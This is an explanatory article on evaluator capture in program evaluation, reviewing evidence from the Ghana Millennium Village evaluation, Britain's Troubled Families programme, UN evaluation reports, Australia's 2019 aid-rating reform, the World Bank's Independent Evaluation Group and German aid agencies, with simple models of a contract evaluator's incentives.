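# What program evaluation research shows about evaluator capture by sponsoring organizations

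## What evaluator capture is and how it could bias a finding

Program evaluation is the systematic assessment of how well a program works and what it achieves. The program may be an aid project, a school curriculum or a health service. The organization that runs or funds it often chooses and pays the evaluator and controls access to sites and records. Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator's choices or findings serve that organization's interest because the evaluator depends on the organization. Much of the research on the problem comes from development aid, education and health.

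In 2012 the Department for International Development (DFID), then the British government's aid ministry, began funding a Millennium Village in northern Ghana. The Millennium Villages Project put money into farming, health, schools and roads at the same time, on the theory that one "big push" would free a poor area from a poverty trap. The Earth Institute at Columbia University led the work with the organization Millennium Promise and a Ghanaian government agency. DFID also ordered an evaluation from a team led by the consultancy Itad. DFID was therefore the sponsor, the organization that pays for an evaluation or controls the access it needs, and that has a stake in the result. Its Ghana office managed the evaluation, so it was the commissioner, the unit that orders the work, sets the questions and accepts the report. The Itad team was the evaluator.

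In *Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* (2018), Barnett, Masset and colleagues compared 35 project villages with 68 control villages over five survey rounds. They subtracted the change in the control villages from the change in the project villages to remove any trend common to both. The project had a statistically significant effect on seven of 28 indicators for the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations targets on poverty, health and schooling. Child stunting fell and school attendance rose, but extreme poverty and hunger did not fall. The team concluded that the same gains could have been achieved at a substantially lower cost.

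That is hardly a captured finding, but DFID's stake was mixed. It had planned a grant of US$18.1 million (the final summary gives US$11 million), and it also wanted to settle a dispute over the project's earlier reports, which critics had faulted for comparing villages only with their own past. DFID and Millennium Promise agreed that an independent evaluation would accompany the new village. A sponsor in that position can accept bad news more easily than one with more to lose.

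To look for capture across many evaluations, researchers need a common scale. An effect size is the difference between the treated and comparison groups, in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome:

effect size = (treated mean − comparison mean) / SD

A program that raises scores by 3 points on a test with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points has an effect size of 0.20 SD. A meta-evaluation is an evaluation of evaluations. The term here includes statistical studies that gather effect sizes or ratings from many reports. Such studies can estimate a sponsor effect, which is the difference between the results of sponsored and independent evaluations of comparable things.

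### Formal and substantive independence

EvalForward, an online community of evaluators, quotes a 2016 United Nations Development Programme report that distinguishes two kinds of independence. Formal independence is freedom from control over how the evaluation proceeds. Substantive independence is objective judgment, undistorted by undue influence. Anyone can check formal independence against a contract and an organization chart, but nobody can observe substantive independence directly.

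Sponsor pressure and compromised judgment can each exist without the other. In *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group, made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics, surveyed 204 academics who had done commissioned research for British government departments. The group asked whether government "leans" on researchers to produce politically useful results and whether researchers "buckle". It uses the term resistance for cases where government leans but the researcher stands firm, so judgment stays sound despite the sponsor's attempt to control it. In cases of docility, the researcher writes what the funder would like to read even though nobody leans.

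Evaluators can become docile without being threatened. Participants in the EvalForward discussion pointed to evaluators who lose their neutrality because they hope for future assignments. An evaluator may also believe in the program. *Reflections on Independence in Evaluation*, by Boehmer, Fernandez Ordonez and Sharma, describes anchoring, in which an evaluator fixes on the one aspect of a program that confirms a preconceived view. Changing who the evaluator reports to does not prevent this. Most of the academics in the LSE survey said they resisted pressure, with varying success. The LSE GV314 Group advises some caution about this result because it relies on researchers' accounts of their own conduct.

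### The steps of a commissioned evaluation

The opportunity to influence an evaluation is much easier to document than actual influence. In *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*, Eckhard and Jankauskas (2019) recorded who held four kinds of resource in 24 United Nations organizations: power over the evaluation agenda, control of budget and staff, access to draft results, and access to the evaluators. In 14 of the 24, the organization's own administration held more of these resources than the member states did. Eckhard and Jankauskas say explicitly that they measured the potential for influence, and they did not observe anyone changing a finding.

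DFID's terms of reference for the Ghana evaluation show what such opportunities look like in practice.

The terms of reference are the document in which the commissioner sets an evaluation's questions, scope and often its budget. A sponsor can leave out the question most likely to embarrass it. DFID instead included such a question, asking whether the village was cost-effective compared with possible alternatives, and the answer was one of the harshest in the final report.

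The commissioner picks the evaluator and sets the fee and the length of the contract. DFID asked for researchers with an international reputation in impact evaluation. It also wanted a ten-year design but offered a first contract of only five years, so the evaluator could hope for a renewal.

At the design stage, the parties settle which outcomes to measure, when to measure them, and what to compare them with. DFID would not require the project to change its work for the evaluation, and expected this to rule out a randomized trial. The reason was practical, since the project delivered one integrated package at a single site. A respondent to the LSE survey described a worse case, in which a department refused a comparison with a realistic control group and the answer to one study was in the end "not worth having".

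**Fieldwork.** Evaluators need access to sites, staff and records, and whoever controls that access can delay it or grant it selectively. DFID expected the village project's own monitoring staff to supply much of the data, and required the evaluator to verify it, by sampling if necessary. This gave the project's managers a sponsor's influence over the fieldwork, although DFID was paying.

The sponsor usually reads the report before anyone else does, and its comments can correct errors or distort findings. In Ghana, an advisory group that included DFID, the Ghanaian government and the project team signed off on key reports.

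A sponsor may control whether and when a report appears. DFID limited this control by requiring publication of all findings, datasets and methods, and the UK Data Archive now holds all five rounds of household data. Boehmer and colleagues see such open data as a separate source of credibility, because outsiders can analyse it and reach their own conclusions.

### Four routes to a favorable record

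A sponsor that wants a favorable record can, without committing fraud, choose a lenient evaluator, shape the evaluation's design, change the report's text or shelve the result.

Honest evaluators differ in how much evidence they require before they call a program a success. A sponsor that keeps rehiring those who require less will collect favorable reports, even if no evaluator changes a word of their report. A sponsor can also shape the design so that the evaluation accurately answers an easier question, for example by measuring an outcome that the program is almost certain to change. Changes to the text can make a weak result sound promising in the summary, even if every table stays the same.

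Shelving, the practice of leaving an unwelcome result unpublished, biases the record even when every published report is correct. Suppose a program has no effect, and many honest studies estimate its effect with a standard error of 0.10 SD. About half the estimates will be above zero by chance. If the sponsor publishes only those, the published average will be about 0.08 SD, and a reader who checks each report will find nothing wrong.

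Outsiders can rarely tell shelving from ordinary delay. The British government launched the Troubled Families Programme in 2012 with £448 million to help about 120,000 families with severe problems. The Department for Communities and Local Government ran the program and commissioned its evaluation from a consortium that included the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR). The department first expected to publish the evaluation in early 2014, and later planned for the end of 2015. In August 2016 a draft leaked to the BBC. According to Civil Service World's *Leaked report casts doubt on Troubled Families programme*, an official told the BBC that the department was holding the report back because of its findings. A departmental spokesperson denied this. The department published the evaluation on October 17, 2016, two days before a parliamentary hearing on the program.

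In the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the department's permanent secretary, Melanie Dawes, testified that interim findings had exposed serious problems with the data. The department had challenged NIESR's treatment of those problems and had brought in a Cambridge academic to review the work. Dawes denied any suppression and said that the evaluation "just was not finished", but the committee's chair called the answers "a bit evasive". Either careful checking of an experimental analysis or reluctance to publish could explain the delay, and the hearing did not settle the matter. NIESR still reported an unfavorable result, finding no consistent evidence that the program had any significant impact.

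### Why a gap between results does not prove bias

The department's payment records for Troubled Families showed successful outcomes for almost all of the 120,000 target families, which looked far better than NIESR's findings. In *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme*, NIESR's evaluators wrote that the two results did not necessarily contradict each other. The payment records counted families whose situation had improved, while NIESR estimated how many had improved beyond those who would have done so without the program. Both figures could be right, so the gap between them doesn't show that the department's was dishonest, but only NIESR's estimate is evidence of whether the program worked.

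The same caution applies when the measure is identical. The gap between sponsored and independent results has two parts:

observed gap = difference in true effects + difference in bias

Capture belongs to the second part, and the first part can be large without it. Organizations that pay for evaluations may have better programs, or may commission a study only once a program has matured. A program may also run better when the sponsor takes part, because the sponsor trains the staff, answers questions and notices when a site departs from the plan. In that case the sponsored study correctly reports a larger effect, but a buyer without the sponsor's help should not expect the same result.

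Chance can produce a gap as well. The LSE GV314 Group coded 215 government-commissioned reports and judged 62 percent of those by in-house researchers to be positive, against 58 percent for private consultants and 52 percent for academics. There were too few reports for these differences to be statistically significant, though their order is what we would expect from capture. Departments may well also give academics different programs to assess.

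Better comparisons hold the true effect still, so that whatever gap remains says more about the evaluator.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored and independent studies of the same program | The program's content | Who ran it, how well, and for whom |
| Two evaluators judging the same project | The project and its actual results | Which evaluator erred, and whether both had the same information |
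| Results before and after a change in the rules on who hires or pays | Lasting traits of the organizations | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Random assignment of evaluators or payment terms | On average, everything except the arrangement under test | Whether the result carries over to other settings |

Randomly assigning evaluators to sponsors gives the clearest answer, but few sponsors will agree to it. A back-check, in which a second party repeats the measurement, strengthens any of these designs by providing a benchmark for accuracy. Without one, a study can show that two evaluators disagree but not which of them is biased.

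### From self-evaluation to safeguards

Concern about evaluator capture predates most of the data on it. In 1972 the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why most organizations fail to evaluate their own activities. He had started out thinking they should, but came to wonder why any of them do. An evaluator has to be ready to change a program, or even its objectives, when the evidence goes against it. But an organization builds up staff, clients and habits around its existing programs, and its managers have reason to defend those programs.

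Picciotto argues in *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions* that hiring an outside evaluator often fails to prevent capture. If the managers of a program hire the evaluator, the evaluator depends on them for the fee and knows less about the program than they do. Picciotto prefers an internal unit whose money and mandate come from the organization's governing board, because program managers cannot punish it and it stays familiar with the work.

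Picciotto sets out four safeguards, which the evaluation heads of the international financial institutions had codified:

- The evaluation unit stands outside the control of the people whose work it judges, and has full access to information.
- It sets its own work program and reports candidly, without restrictions from management.
- Its staff do not judge activities in which they have a personal or professional interest.
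- Management cannot interfere with its budget, its hiring or the content of its reports.

All of this assumes the board wants to hear the truth. Picciotto also warns that evaluators who become isolated from program staff lose information.

Outside organizations that now test general-purpose AI models for dangerous behavior could also be captured, because they often need access that only the model's developer can grant. The developer has a product to sell and a reputation to protect, so it can be in the same position as a sponsor even when it doesn't pay the evaluator.

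## Deciding who commissions an aid evaluation

An aid organization has three main options for who commissions an evaluation, and the choice affects every later step. The unit that runs the project, often a country office, can order the evaluation. A central evaluation unit at headquarters can order it, at some distance from the people whose work is under review. Or the organization can leave the job to an outside body.

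The operating unit knows the project best and can act on the findings soonest, but it would be commissioning an evaluation of its own work. A central unit has less at stake in any one project, though it needs the operating unit's help to get records and interviews. An outside body has the least reason to protect the project, but usually also has the weakest right to see its files. In the United Nations system, central units follow a regular evaluation plan, while operating units commission evaluations as the need arises or when a donor asks. When an operating unit commissions an evaluation, the central unit usually just comments on the terms of reference, the evaluator's opening plan and the draft.

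Operating units sometimes get unfavorable findings from the evaluations they commission, as DFID's Ghana office did. Researchers have to compare many reports to find out whether these units get more favorable findings on average.

### Reports that operating units order

*Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations* (Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, 2024) compares 1,082 evaluation reports that nine UN organizations published between 2012 and 2020. It records whether an operating unit or the central evaluation unit commissioned each one.

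Most UN evaluations give no overall score, so they measured how positive the text was. A language model sorted all 995,743 sentences into positive, negative and neutral. A sentence praising a project's partnerships counts as positive, for example, and a sentence stating the purpose of the evaluation counts as neutral. The model classified 89 percent of sentences correctly. Eckhard and colleagues then dropped the neutral sentences and calculated, for each report:

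share positive = positive sentences / (positive + negative sentences)

In the executive summaries, an average of 55 percent of the sentences expressing praise or criticism were positive when an operating unit had commissioned the report, compared with 46 percent when the central unit had. Individual summaries ranged from about 5 percent to 100 percent, so the commissioner explains only a small part of the variation. The gap was still 9 percentage points among reports from the same organization, after adjusting for changes over the years. An average summary contains about 60 such sentences, so five or six more of them were positive when the operating unit was the commissioner.

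In the main text of the reports, the gap was 4.8 points, about half as large. Officials told the research team that policymakers rarely have time to read a full report of several hundred pages. The difference is therefore largest in the part policymakers are most likely to read.

Part of the 9-point gap probably reflects what the two kinds of commissioner choose to evaluate. A country office is likely to order an evaluation of a single project, whereas a central unit may look at a strategy for the whole organization, and earlier research found that single projects reach their goals more easily. When Eckhard and colleagues controlled for the type of activity and for the organization's size, autonomy and general performance, the gap shrank to about 5 points. That figure is safer to quote, but the model behind it no longer compares reports within the same organization, and none of the four models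 in their main table combines that comparison with these controls.

Selection could also explain some of the remaining gap, since an operating unit that chooses which projects to evaluate can choose the ones that are going well. Without back-checks, the study cannot show whether operating units' reports are too favorable or central units' reports too harsh. Eckhard and colleagues attribute the gap to evaluators who either give in to pressure or anticipate what the commissioner wants. Earlier surveys of evaluators make that plausible, but the text of a report does not show why its author wrote it that way.

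### Control of the evaluation unit's budget and staff

Picciotto wanted evaluation units to depend on the governing board rather than on management. In some UN organizations, the member states on the board appoint the head of evaluation and approve the unit's budget and agenda. In others, senior management makes these decisions, and in a third group the board and management share them. Eckhard and colleagues picked three organizations of each type.

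The researchers expected reports to be more positive where management was in control, but found little sign of this. Summaries averaged 54 percent positive under management control and 51 percent under member-state control, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors. The study had three organizations in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

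They also expected the two influences to add up, so that the most positive reports would come from operating units in organizations where management controlled the evaluation system. Their article states that the result pointed in the expected direction. The regression table shows the reverse. In organizations under member-state control, the estimated gap between operating-unit and central-unit reports was 0.070. The extra term for management control was −0.062, which almost cancels it:

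| Who controls the evaluation system | How much more positive operating units' summaries were |
|---|---|
| Member states | 7.0 points |
| Member states and management together | 6.4 points |
| Management | 0.8 points |

The raw averages followed the expected pattern, which reversed only in the model with controls. The other coefficients indicate that central units' summaries were about equally positive whether the units were under management or member states. This counts against one explanation for the small gap under management control, that management had made its central unit as lenient as the country offices.

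This evidence is too weak to conclude that management control makes operating units more candid. The contrast depends entirely on a few organizations, and in the mixed group only the World Health Organization published both kinds of report. Nine organizations are also too few for the usual margins of error to be reliable. Eckhard and colleagues found that the interaction did not persist in other versions of the model, and they rejected the hypothesis.

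Control of the budget did seem to affect what evaluators recommended. The final report of the same research project, *Abschlussbericht für DFG Projekt "A 'gold standard' of institutional assessment?"*, adds a hand-coded sample of recommendations from 240 reports. Where management controlled the evaluation unit, the recommendations were broader and less specific. They tended to favor more resources for the organization and avoid proposals for more oversight. Where member states controlled it, the recommendations were more targeted and concentrated on accountability. A governing board that checks only whether the findings are candid could miss this difference.

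### How a change of reviewer lowered Australia's ratings

In 2019 the Australian government changed who reviewed some of its project ratings but not others. This allows a better test than comparing different reports.

The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) runs most of Australia's aid. Every project with a budget above AU$3 million gets a yearly appraisal, which includes scores from 1 to 6 for effectiveness and efficiency. Project managers and their supervisors draft the scores. Until 2019, senior managers then reviewed every score. According to an account published by RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, managers rated their own programs, and the share they considered satisfactory rose to 90 percent or more.

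From 2019, DFAT's central evaluation unit took over the review of final ratings, which projects receive when they end. It hired outside consultants and let them change scores. Managers and their superiors remained responsible for rating ongoing projects. Wood and Howes (2024), in *The impact of independent review on assessments of aid project effectiveness*, used this difference to estimate the reform's effect. They had 3,096 appraisals from 2014 to 2022, 16 percent of them final, and averaged the scores for effectiveness and efficiency.

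Their method, difference-in-differences, follows the same logic as the comparison of villages in Ghana. Here the ongoing projects serve as the control group, because they went through most of the same changes in Australian aid without the new review:

effect of reform = change in final ratings − change in ongoing ratings

The figures in the table are calculated from Wood and Howes's simplest model. They are in rating points, relative to the average ongoing project before 2019.

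| | Before 2019 | From 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing projects (same review throughout) | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Completed projects (new review from 2019) | −0.03 | −0.35 | −0.32 |

Before the reform, final and ongoing ratings were almost identical. Afterward, final ratings fell by 0.32 while ongoing ratings rose by 0.10, so the reform's estimated effect is −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42.

This calculation is only valid if both kinds of rating would have moved in parallel without the reform. Nobody can observe that, but before the reform, between 2014 and 2018, the two trends differed by a statistically insignificant 0.03 points a year. Wood and Howes also checked whether managers had rushed to close weak projects before the stricter review began, and found no surge in early closures. When they compared each project's final rating with its own earlier ratings, which removes any lasting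 difference between projects, the estimated fall was 0.45.

Most ratings on the 1-to-6 scale sit close together, with a standard deviation of 0.65. The fall of 0.42 to 0.45 points is therefore roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The share of completed projects with satisfactory effectiveness (a score of 4 or higher) fell by about 21 percentage points relative to ongoing projects.

The effect varied by year. Final ratings dropped in 2019 and further in 2021. Wood and Howes think the second drop probably reflects the COVID-19 pandemic, which outside reviewers recorded and project managers did not. But DFAT also reworded its forms in 2021. Until then, the final appraisal covered whether the project had achieved its expected "outputs and outcomes". The new form covered only outcomes at the end of the project, while the form for ongoing projects kept both words. This made the final standard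 somewhat stricter, because an output, such as a number of trained teachers, is usually easier to deliver than an outcome, such as better reading.

Wood and Howes consider this change minor and point out that DFAT blamed the pandemic for weaker performance. Part of the wider gap may be real, because a manager whose project still had years to run could honestly expect to make up for the disruption, while a manager whose project ended in 2021 could not.

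Neither complication affects 2019 or 2020. Relative to ongoing projects, the share of completed projects with satisfactory effectiveness was 20 points lower in 2019 than in 2018, and 23 points lower in 2020. When Wood and Howes compared projects with their own earlier ratings, the falls were 21 points in 2019 and 8 points in 2020, and the 2020 fall was not statistically significant. The evidence for an immediate effect is good, but the size of the effect in later years is less certain.

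Wood and Howes, in *The impact of independence on reported aid performance*, later presented the same comparison in a peer-reviewed article.

#### Papua New Guinea

Managers do not all inflate project ratings equally, so the inflation can distort comparisons. Some researchers had defended using such data on the assumption that the inflation was uniform, but Papua New Guinea is a counterexample. It receives more Australian aid than any other country, and weak governance and violence make projects hard to run there. Its projects scored close to those of the median recipient country under internal review, but it ranked fourth from the bottom in the ratings that outside consultants had reviewed.

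Wood and Howes estimated that outside review lowered ratings by around 0.75 points in the country where Australia spent the most, about 0.35 points more than elsewhere. The 0.75-point drop is more than one standard deviation. A minister who used the old ratings to decide where aid was working would have been misled about that country.

Lower ratings are not automatically more accurate. The consultants had the full project records and could ask for more information, and project teams could contest a revised score. These are reasons to trust the new ratings, but nobody back-checked them. The Papua New Guinea result supports them slightly, because ratings fell most there, and outside observers already had reason to doubt the country's original ratings.

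### Why paid reviewers marked their client down

The consultants depended on DFAT for their fee and perhaps for their next contract. Lowering a score made DFAT look worse and could create work for its staff, since a project with low ratings may need a formal rescue plan. If whoever pays simply decides the result, the reform should have had no effect. Wood and Howes also saw little reason beforehand to expect one.

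The first of their two main explanations is that inflating scores would have put the consultants' professional reputations at risk. The firm was well established, its leading staff had long careers in Australian aid, and its evaluators belonged to the Australian Evaluation Society, so they had reputations among people who cared about sound evaluation.

Second, the consultants worked for the evaluation unit rather than for the country teams whose ratings they were checking. The unit's job was to produce credible appraisals, so it had less reason than the country teams to pressure the consultants. The same department paid the fee either way, but a consultant who wanted another contract from the unit may well have had more to gain by being strict.

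The second explanation is more useful for designing an evaluation system, because a sponsor can choose which of its units hires the evaluator but cannot easily create professional norms. It also fits the UN study, in which reports differed according to which unit had ordered them. Even so, evaluators may have been just as responsive to their client as before, but to a client with different wishes. Reviewers can also be too strict, since those paid to check ratings may feel that they have to find something to correct.

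DFAT's stake in the scores also fell during the same period. In May 2020 it made average project performance a "third tier" indicator in its public reporting, with no target. Only one newspaper article covered the drop in ratings. Wood and Howes suggest that the scores' lower profile may have made DFAT feel safe letting the consultants downgrade projects. The change in reporting cannot by itself explain the gap between final and ongoing ratings, because it applied to both. But a department whose budget depended on the scores might not have tolerated the same reviewers for long.

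The reform also changed several things at once. A different unit managed the review, outsiders carried it out, and they could overrule the managers. Separating their effects would require a comparison with reviews in which country teams hired the same consultants, or in which the central unit used its own staff. Wood and Howes had no such comparison, and they leave the choice between their explanations to future research.

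### The World Bank's central evaluation unit

The World Bank has had a strong central evaluation unit for decades. The head of its Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) reports to the Bank's board of directors. Only the board can remove the head, who cannot later return to a job on the lending side. Staff who run projects can comment on IEG's draft reports but cannot edit them.

When a World Bank project ends, its manager writes a completion report and rates the result. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviews every self-evaluation and completed 307 reviews in fiscal year 2025. These are desk reviews based on the manager's report and an interview with the manager. For a smaller number of projects, the group also writes a fuller assessment, which usually includes a visit to the country.

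Kilby and Michaelowa (2016), in *What influences World Bank project evaluations?*, compared the ratings from these fuller assessments with the earlier ones. IEG switched the rating between satisfactory and unsatisfactory for 16 percent of 1,590 projects. The sample that Kilby and Michaelowa analysed in detail had 157 downgrades and 45 upgrades.

Kilby and Michaelowa point out that most of the projects had started with a satisfactory rating, which can only go down on a two-level scale. IEG overturned similar shares of the satisfactory and unsatisfactory ratings (14.6 and 15.4 percent), so the larger number of downgrades is not clear evidence of inflated self-ratings.

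Equal rates mean a reader could trust a good rating about as much as a bad one, but the share of projects rated satisfactory is a better measure of inflation. That share fell from about 79 percent to about 70 percent after IEG's assessments. IEG chose a disproportionate number of highly rated projects to assess, which exaggerates the fall a little. If the same rates applied to all completed projects, 73 percent of which had satisfactory ratings, the share would still drop by six or seven points.

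Even this probably understates the difference between IEG and the project managers. Since the mid-1990s, the earlier rating in the database has already been through IEG's desk review, so many of these comparisons are between two IEG ratings. But IEG typically completed its assessment about two years after the first rating, and some projects may have got worse in the meantime. Malik and Stone, in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending* (2018), report that IEG disagrees with managers' own ratings in about 20 percent of cases and usually lowers them.

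#### Influence on the central unit

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) is independent of project managers, but it answers to the Bank's board, which represents member governments, some of which have an interest in how a project looks. Kilby and Michaelowa tested whether a borrowing country's political importance affected IEG's ratings, after accounting for the earlier rating. The chance of a satisfactory rating was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for countries that held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council when IEG assessed the project. Large borrowers accounted for most of this effect.

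They suspect, without direct evidence, that the United States or other wealthy shareholders intervened on behalf of countries whose votes they needed. They also tested American aid, military aid, voting in the UN General Assembly and membership of the World Bank's own board, and found that none had a robust effect on ratings. With so many tests, one positive result could be a coincidence, although it held up under several changes to the model.

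Board membership was associated with the timing of the reports. Assessments that changed a rating took about a year longer than others. For countries with a seat on the board, downgrades took longer still, and upgrades came out faster than assessments that left the rating unchanged. A delay can make an unwelcome rating arrive too late to matter, even if the rating is accurate.

IEG's staff also have their own preferences. They were more likely to assess projects in countries that attracted many tourists, and they completed those assessments sooner. Kilby and Michaelowa suggest that this may be a harmless preference for pleasant working conditions. But it meant that projects in countries with fewer tourists received less scrutiny, and managers' reports from those countries may be the hardest to check without a visit.

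#### Companies with an interest in the rating

Companies that work on a project may also benefit from a good rating, because the World Bank can withhold money when a project falls short of its goals, which would hurt contractors. Malik and Stone looked for signs that such companies influenced project managers' ratings.

Malik and Stone needed a measure of performance other than the rating itself. Their research assistants read 4,206 completion reports and scored each project objective from 0 (no progress) to 4 (fully achieved). Each project's average score showed how much it had accomplished according to the details in the manager's own report. Malik and Stone could then check whether the headline rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, was higher than those details justified.

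One study of World Bank projects found that when one of the world's 500 largest companies had a management contract on a project, its rating was 0.36 points higher than for projects with similar scores. The study found no evidence that these companies improved performance. Payments to the borrowing country were also higher than performance warranted. The study interprets this as a sign that companies lobbied for the money and that World Bank staff went along by inflating the ratings.

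The evidence on ratings is thinner than this account suggests. Only about 25 of the 1,167 projects in the analysis, or 2 percent, had such a contractor. When Malik and Stone included every large multinational contractor, with or without management duties, the effect was no longer statistically significant in their main model. For British companies, the estimate was 1.7 points in the opposite direction on a six-point scale. Malik and Stone argue that only American and Japanese firms have enough political access to the World Bank, but an estimate that large probably comes from very few projects.

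Malik and Stone's coded scores cover only whether a project achieved its objectives, while a headline rating is also supposed to reflect efficiency and the relevance of those objectives. Large companies might work on projects that do better on those two criteria, which would raise their ratings for a legitimate reason. If managers inflated the details of their reports along with the headline rating, the method would not detect the inflation.

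The distortion they describe starts in the manager's report, which is also the main evidence for IEG's desk review. A central unit that relies on such reports can correct a rating that contradicts the details in the report, but it has little chance of spotting details that are wrong. Fieldwork would help, but it takes more staff time. IEG once aimed to give every project a fuller assessment, but it had cut that target to 25 percent of projects by 1997 as their number grew. By 2011 each assessment took an average of six weeks of staff time.

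### Commissioning from outside the organization

In all of these comparisons, the more independent commissioner was still a unit of the aid organization. None of the studies compares a central unit with an outside body that commissions evaluations of the same projects, so the case for using an outside body rests on extrapolation. If ratings fall when headquarters commissions evaluations instead of the country office, they might fall again when an outside body does. They might also stay the same, if most of the leniency came from managers judging their own projects, or become less accurate because the outside body knows too little.

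According to Devpolicy's *Friendly pressure* (2026), no Australian government has commissioned an independent review of its aid program since 2011. The only regular external assessment of the whole program comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose donor countries take turns reviewing each other. Finland and Ireland led the 2025 review of Australia.

These reviewers do not depend on Australia for a fee, but every donor country is reviewed in turn, which gives all of them a reason to soften their criticism. A peer review also covers a country's aid policy as a whole, so it cannot replace ratings of individual projects. For project ratings, the cheapest arrangement with good evidence behind it is the one Australia adopted in 2019, in which managers still write the first appraisal and a central unit hires outsiders who can change it.

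## Choosing and paying the evaluator

The unit that commissions an evaluation chooses the evaluator and negotiates the fee. Many evaluators depend on regularly winning new contracts, so the hope of further work can bias a report even if the client never asks for a favorable one.

An evaluator can lose work after an unfavorable report even when the client does not intend to punish the evaluator. The report may lead a ministry to close the program, which then needs no more evaluations.

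### What a favorable report is worth

An invented example shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose a sponsor renews an evaluator's contract with a probability of 0.8 after a favorable report and 0.5 after an unfavorable one, and the relationship ends the first time the sponsor does not renew. If p is the chance of each renewal, the expected number of further contracts is:

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

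An evaluator who always writes favorable reports can expect 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 further contracts, compared with 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for an evaluator who always writes unfavorable ones.

A single unfavorable report does less damage. If the evaluator goes back to favorable reports afterward, the expected number of contracts is 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 2.5, which is 1.5 fewer than if every report were favorable. The loss is more than one contract because an evaluator who loses the next contract also loses any that would have followed it.

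A fixed term reduces the incentive. The table uses the same invented probabilities and limits the number of renewals.

| Renewals allowed | Further contracts, always favorable | Further contracts, always unfavorable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two | 1.44 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Losing a contract costs an evaluator less if they have other clients. If each contract pays $50,000 and the evaluator can find no other work, losing three costs $150,000. If other clients would fill the same time with work worth $40,000 per contract, the loss falls to $30,000.

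A reputation for rigor can also offset the contracts lost by being strict. If strict reports brought in two extra contracts from other clients, the evaluator would lose one contract overall instead of three, and with four extra contracts it would gain one. But this reputation helps only if the other clients want rigor rather than good news.

### How an evaluator and a project manager can collude

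In *What Determines Evaluation Outcomes?*, Michaelowa and Borrmann (2005) formally model these incentives in development aid. In their model, an aid agency employs a project manager and sends an evaluator to judge the project. Politicians then set the agency's budget based partly on the results it reports.

The agency is best off with some favorable bias in its evaluations, up to the point where the drawbacks outweigh the benefit of a better-looking result. The less accurate a report is, the more likely journalists or campaigners are to notice. A manager who expects a lenient evaluation also has less reason to work hard, which makes the project worse.

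The evaluator chooses the amount of bias, written λ (lambda), which is the reported result minus the true one. In simplified notation, the evaluator's payoff is:

payoff = (1 − θ) × approval(λ) + θ × quality(λ) + ease(λ)

Approval is the agency's satisfaction with the report, which may lead to more work for the evaluator. Quality is the report's effect on the evaluator's professional reputation, and it falls as bias rises. Ease is how pleasant the job is, and it rises with bias because a helpful project manager makes the work easier and the findings less objective. The number θ (theta) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the evaluator could do without this agency. It is near 0 for an evaluator with no other prospects, who cares a lot about approval, and near 1 for an evaluator with many clients, who cares more about quality.

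Nothing in the formula reduces the weight the evaluator gives to ease, so even one with plenty of other clients will accept some bias in return for an easier job. Having other clients therefore protects an evaluator from the agency's influence, but not from the project manager's.

A manager can bring about this kind of collusion without a bribe, by arranging interviews and field trips, choosing the documents and having answers ready. The manager may also offer dinner or sightseeing. An evaluator who accepts saves a lot of time but sees the project from the manager's side. The evaluation may even end up more biased than the agency wanted.

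Michaelowa and Borrmann expect collusion to be worst under these conditions:

- The project manager chooses the evaluator.
- The manager is still in the job when the evaluation takes place. A few years after a project ends, its manager has usually moved on and has less help to offer.
- The result decides whether the project, and with it the manager's contract, will continue.
- The evaluator is short of time and money and so depends on the manager's help.

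The model also supports Picciotto's view that hiring an outside evaluator does not guarantee independence. German aid agencies generally wanted reports in German, which shielded German consultants from foreign competition but left them dependent on a few buyers. By contrast, the head of the World Bank's evaluation unit had a fixed term that could be renewed only once and could not move to the lending side afterward, which gave that person good reason to impress employers elsewhere with careful work.

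### When project managers chose their evaluators

Michaelowa and Borrmann compared their predictions with results from the World Bank and three German organizations: the Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development (BMZ), which oversaw German aid; the German Technical Cooperation agency (GTZ), which sent experts to work on projects; and the development bank KfW, which financed projects. In 2000 GTZ began letting project managers choose who carried out progress reviews of their ongoing projects. Managers tended to pick a colleague who ran another project and might later pick them as a reviewer.

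| Share of projects rated successful | 1994–2000 | 1998–99 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTZ progress reviews | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| KfW evaluations after completion | 70% | 66% | 73% |
| World Bank evaluation unit's fuller assessments | 72% | 76% | 73% |

Michaelowa and Borrmann link the new rule to GTZ's rise to 97 percent. The timing fits, but their data cover only one year under that rule, and jumps of this size were common. GTZ's rate had risen by 14 points between 1994 and 1995, KfW's rose by 13 the following year, and the World Bank's rose by 15 the year after that.

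The ministry ordered its own evaluations of projects run by both German agencies, which provide a better test. Those evaluations rated 67 percent of GTZ projects and 71 percent of KfW projects successful. KfW's own figure was 74 percent, close to the ministry's, but GTZ's was 87 percent. GTZ's high success rate therefore probably came from lenient reviews rather than better projects.

That comparison has weaknesses too. The ministry's figures cover 1990 to 1996 and GTZ's cover 1994 to 2000, and nobody could match individual projects. GTZ's reviews had also already rated almost nine in ten projects successful in 1995 and 1996, well above the ministry's ratings. Most of what made GTZ's reviews so favorable was therefore in place before managers gained the right to choose the evaluator.

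GTZ's reviewers were slightly more positive than the managers, who rated 84 percent of projects successful in their final reports. At the World Bank, by contrast, the evaluation unit's fuller assessments usually lowered the managers' ratings. Michaelowa and Borrmann suggest that GTZ managers had more to lose halfway through, when a bad review could end the project, than in a final report. A simpler explanation is that projects often look promising halfway through and disappoint later.

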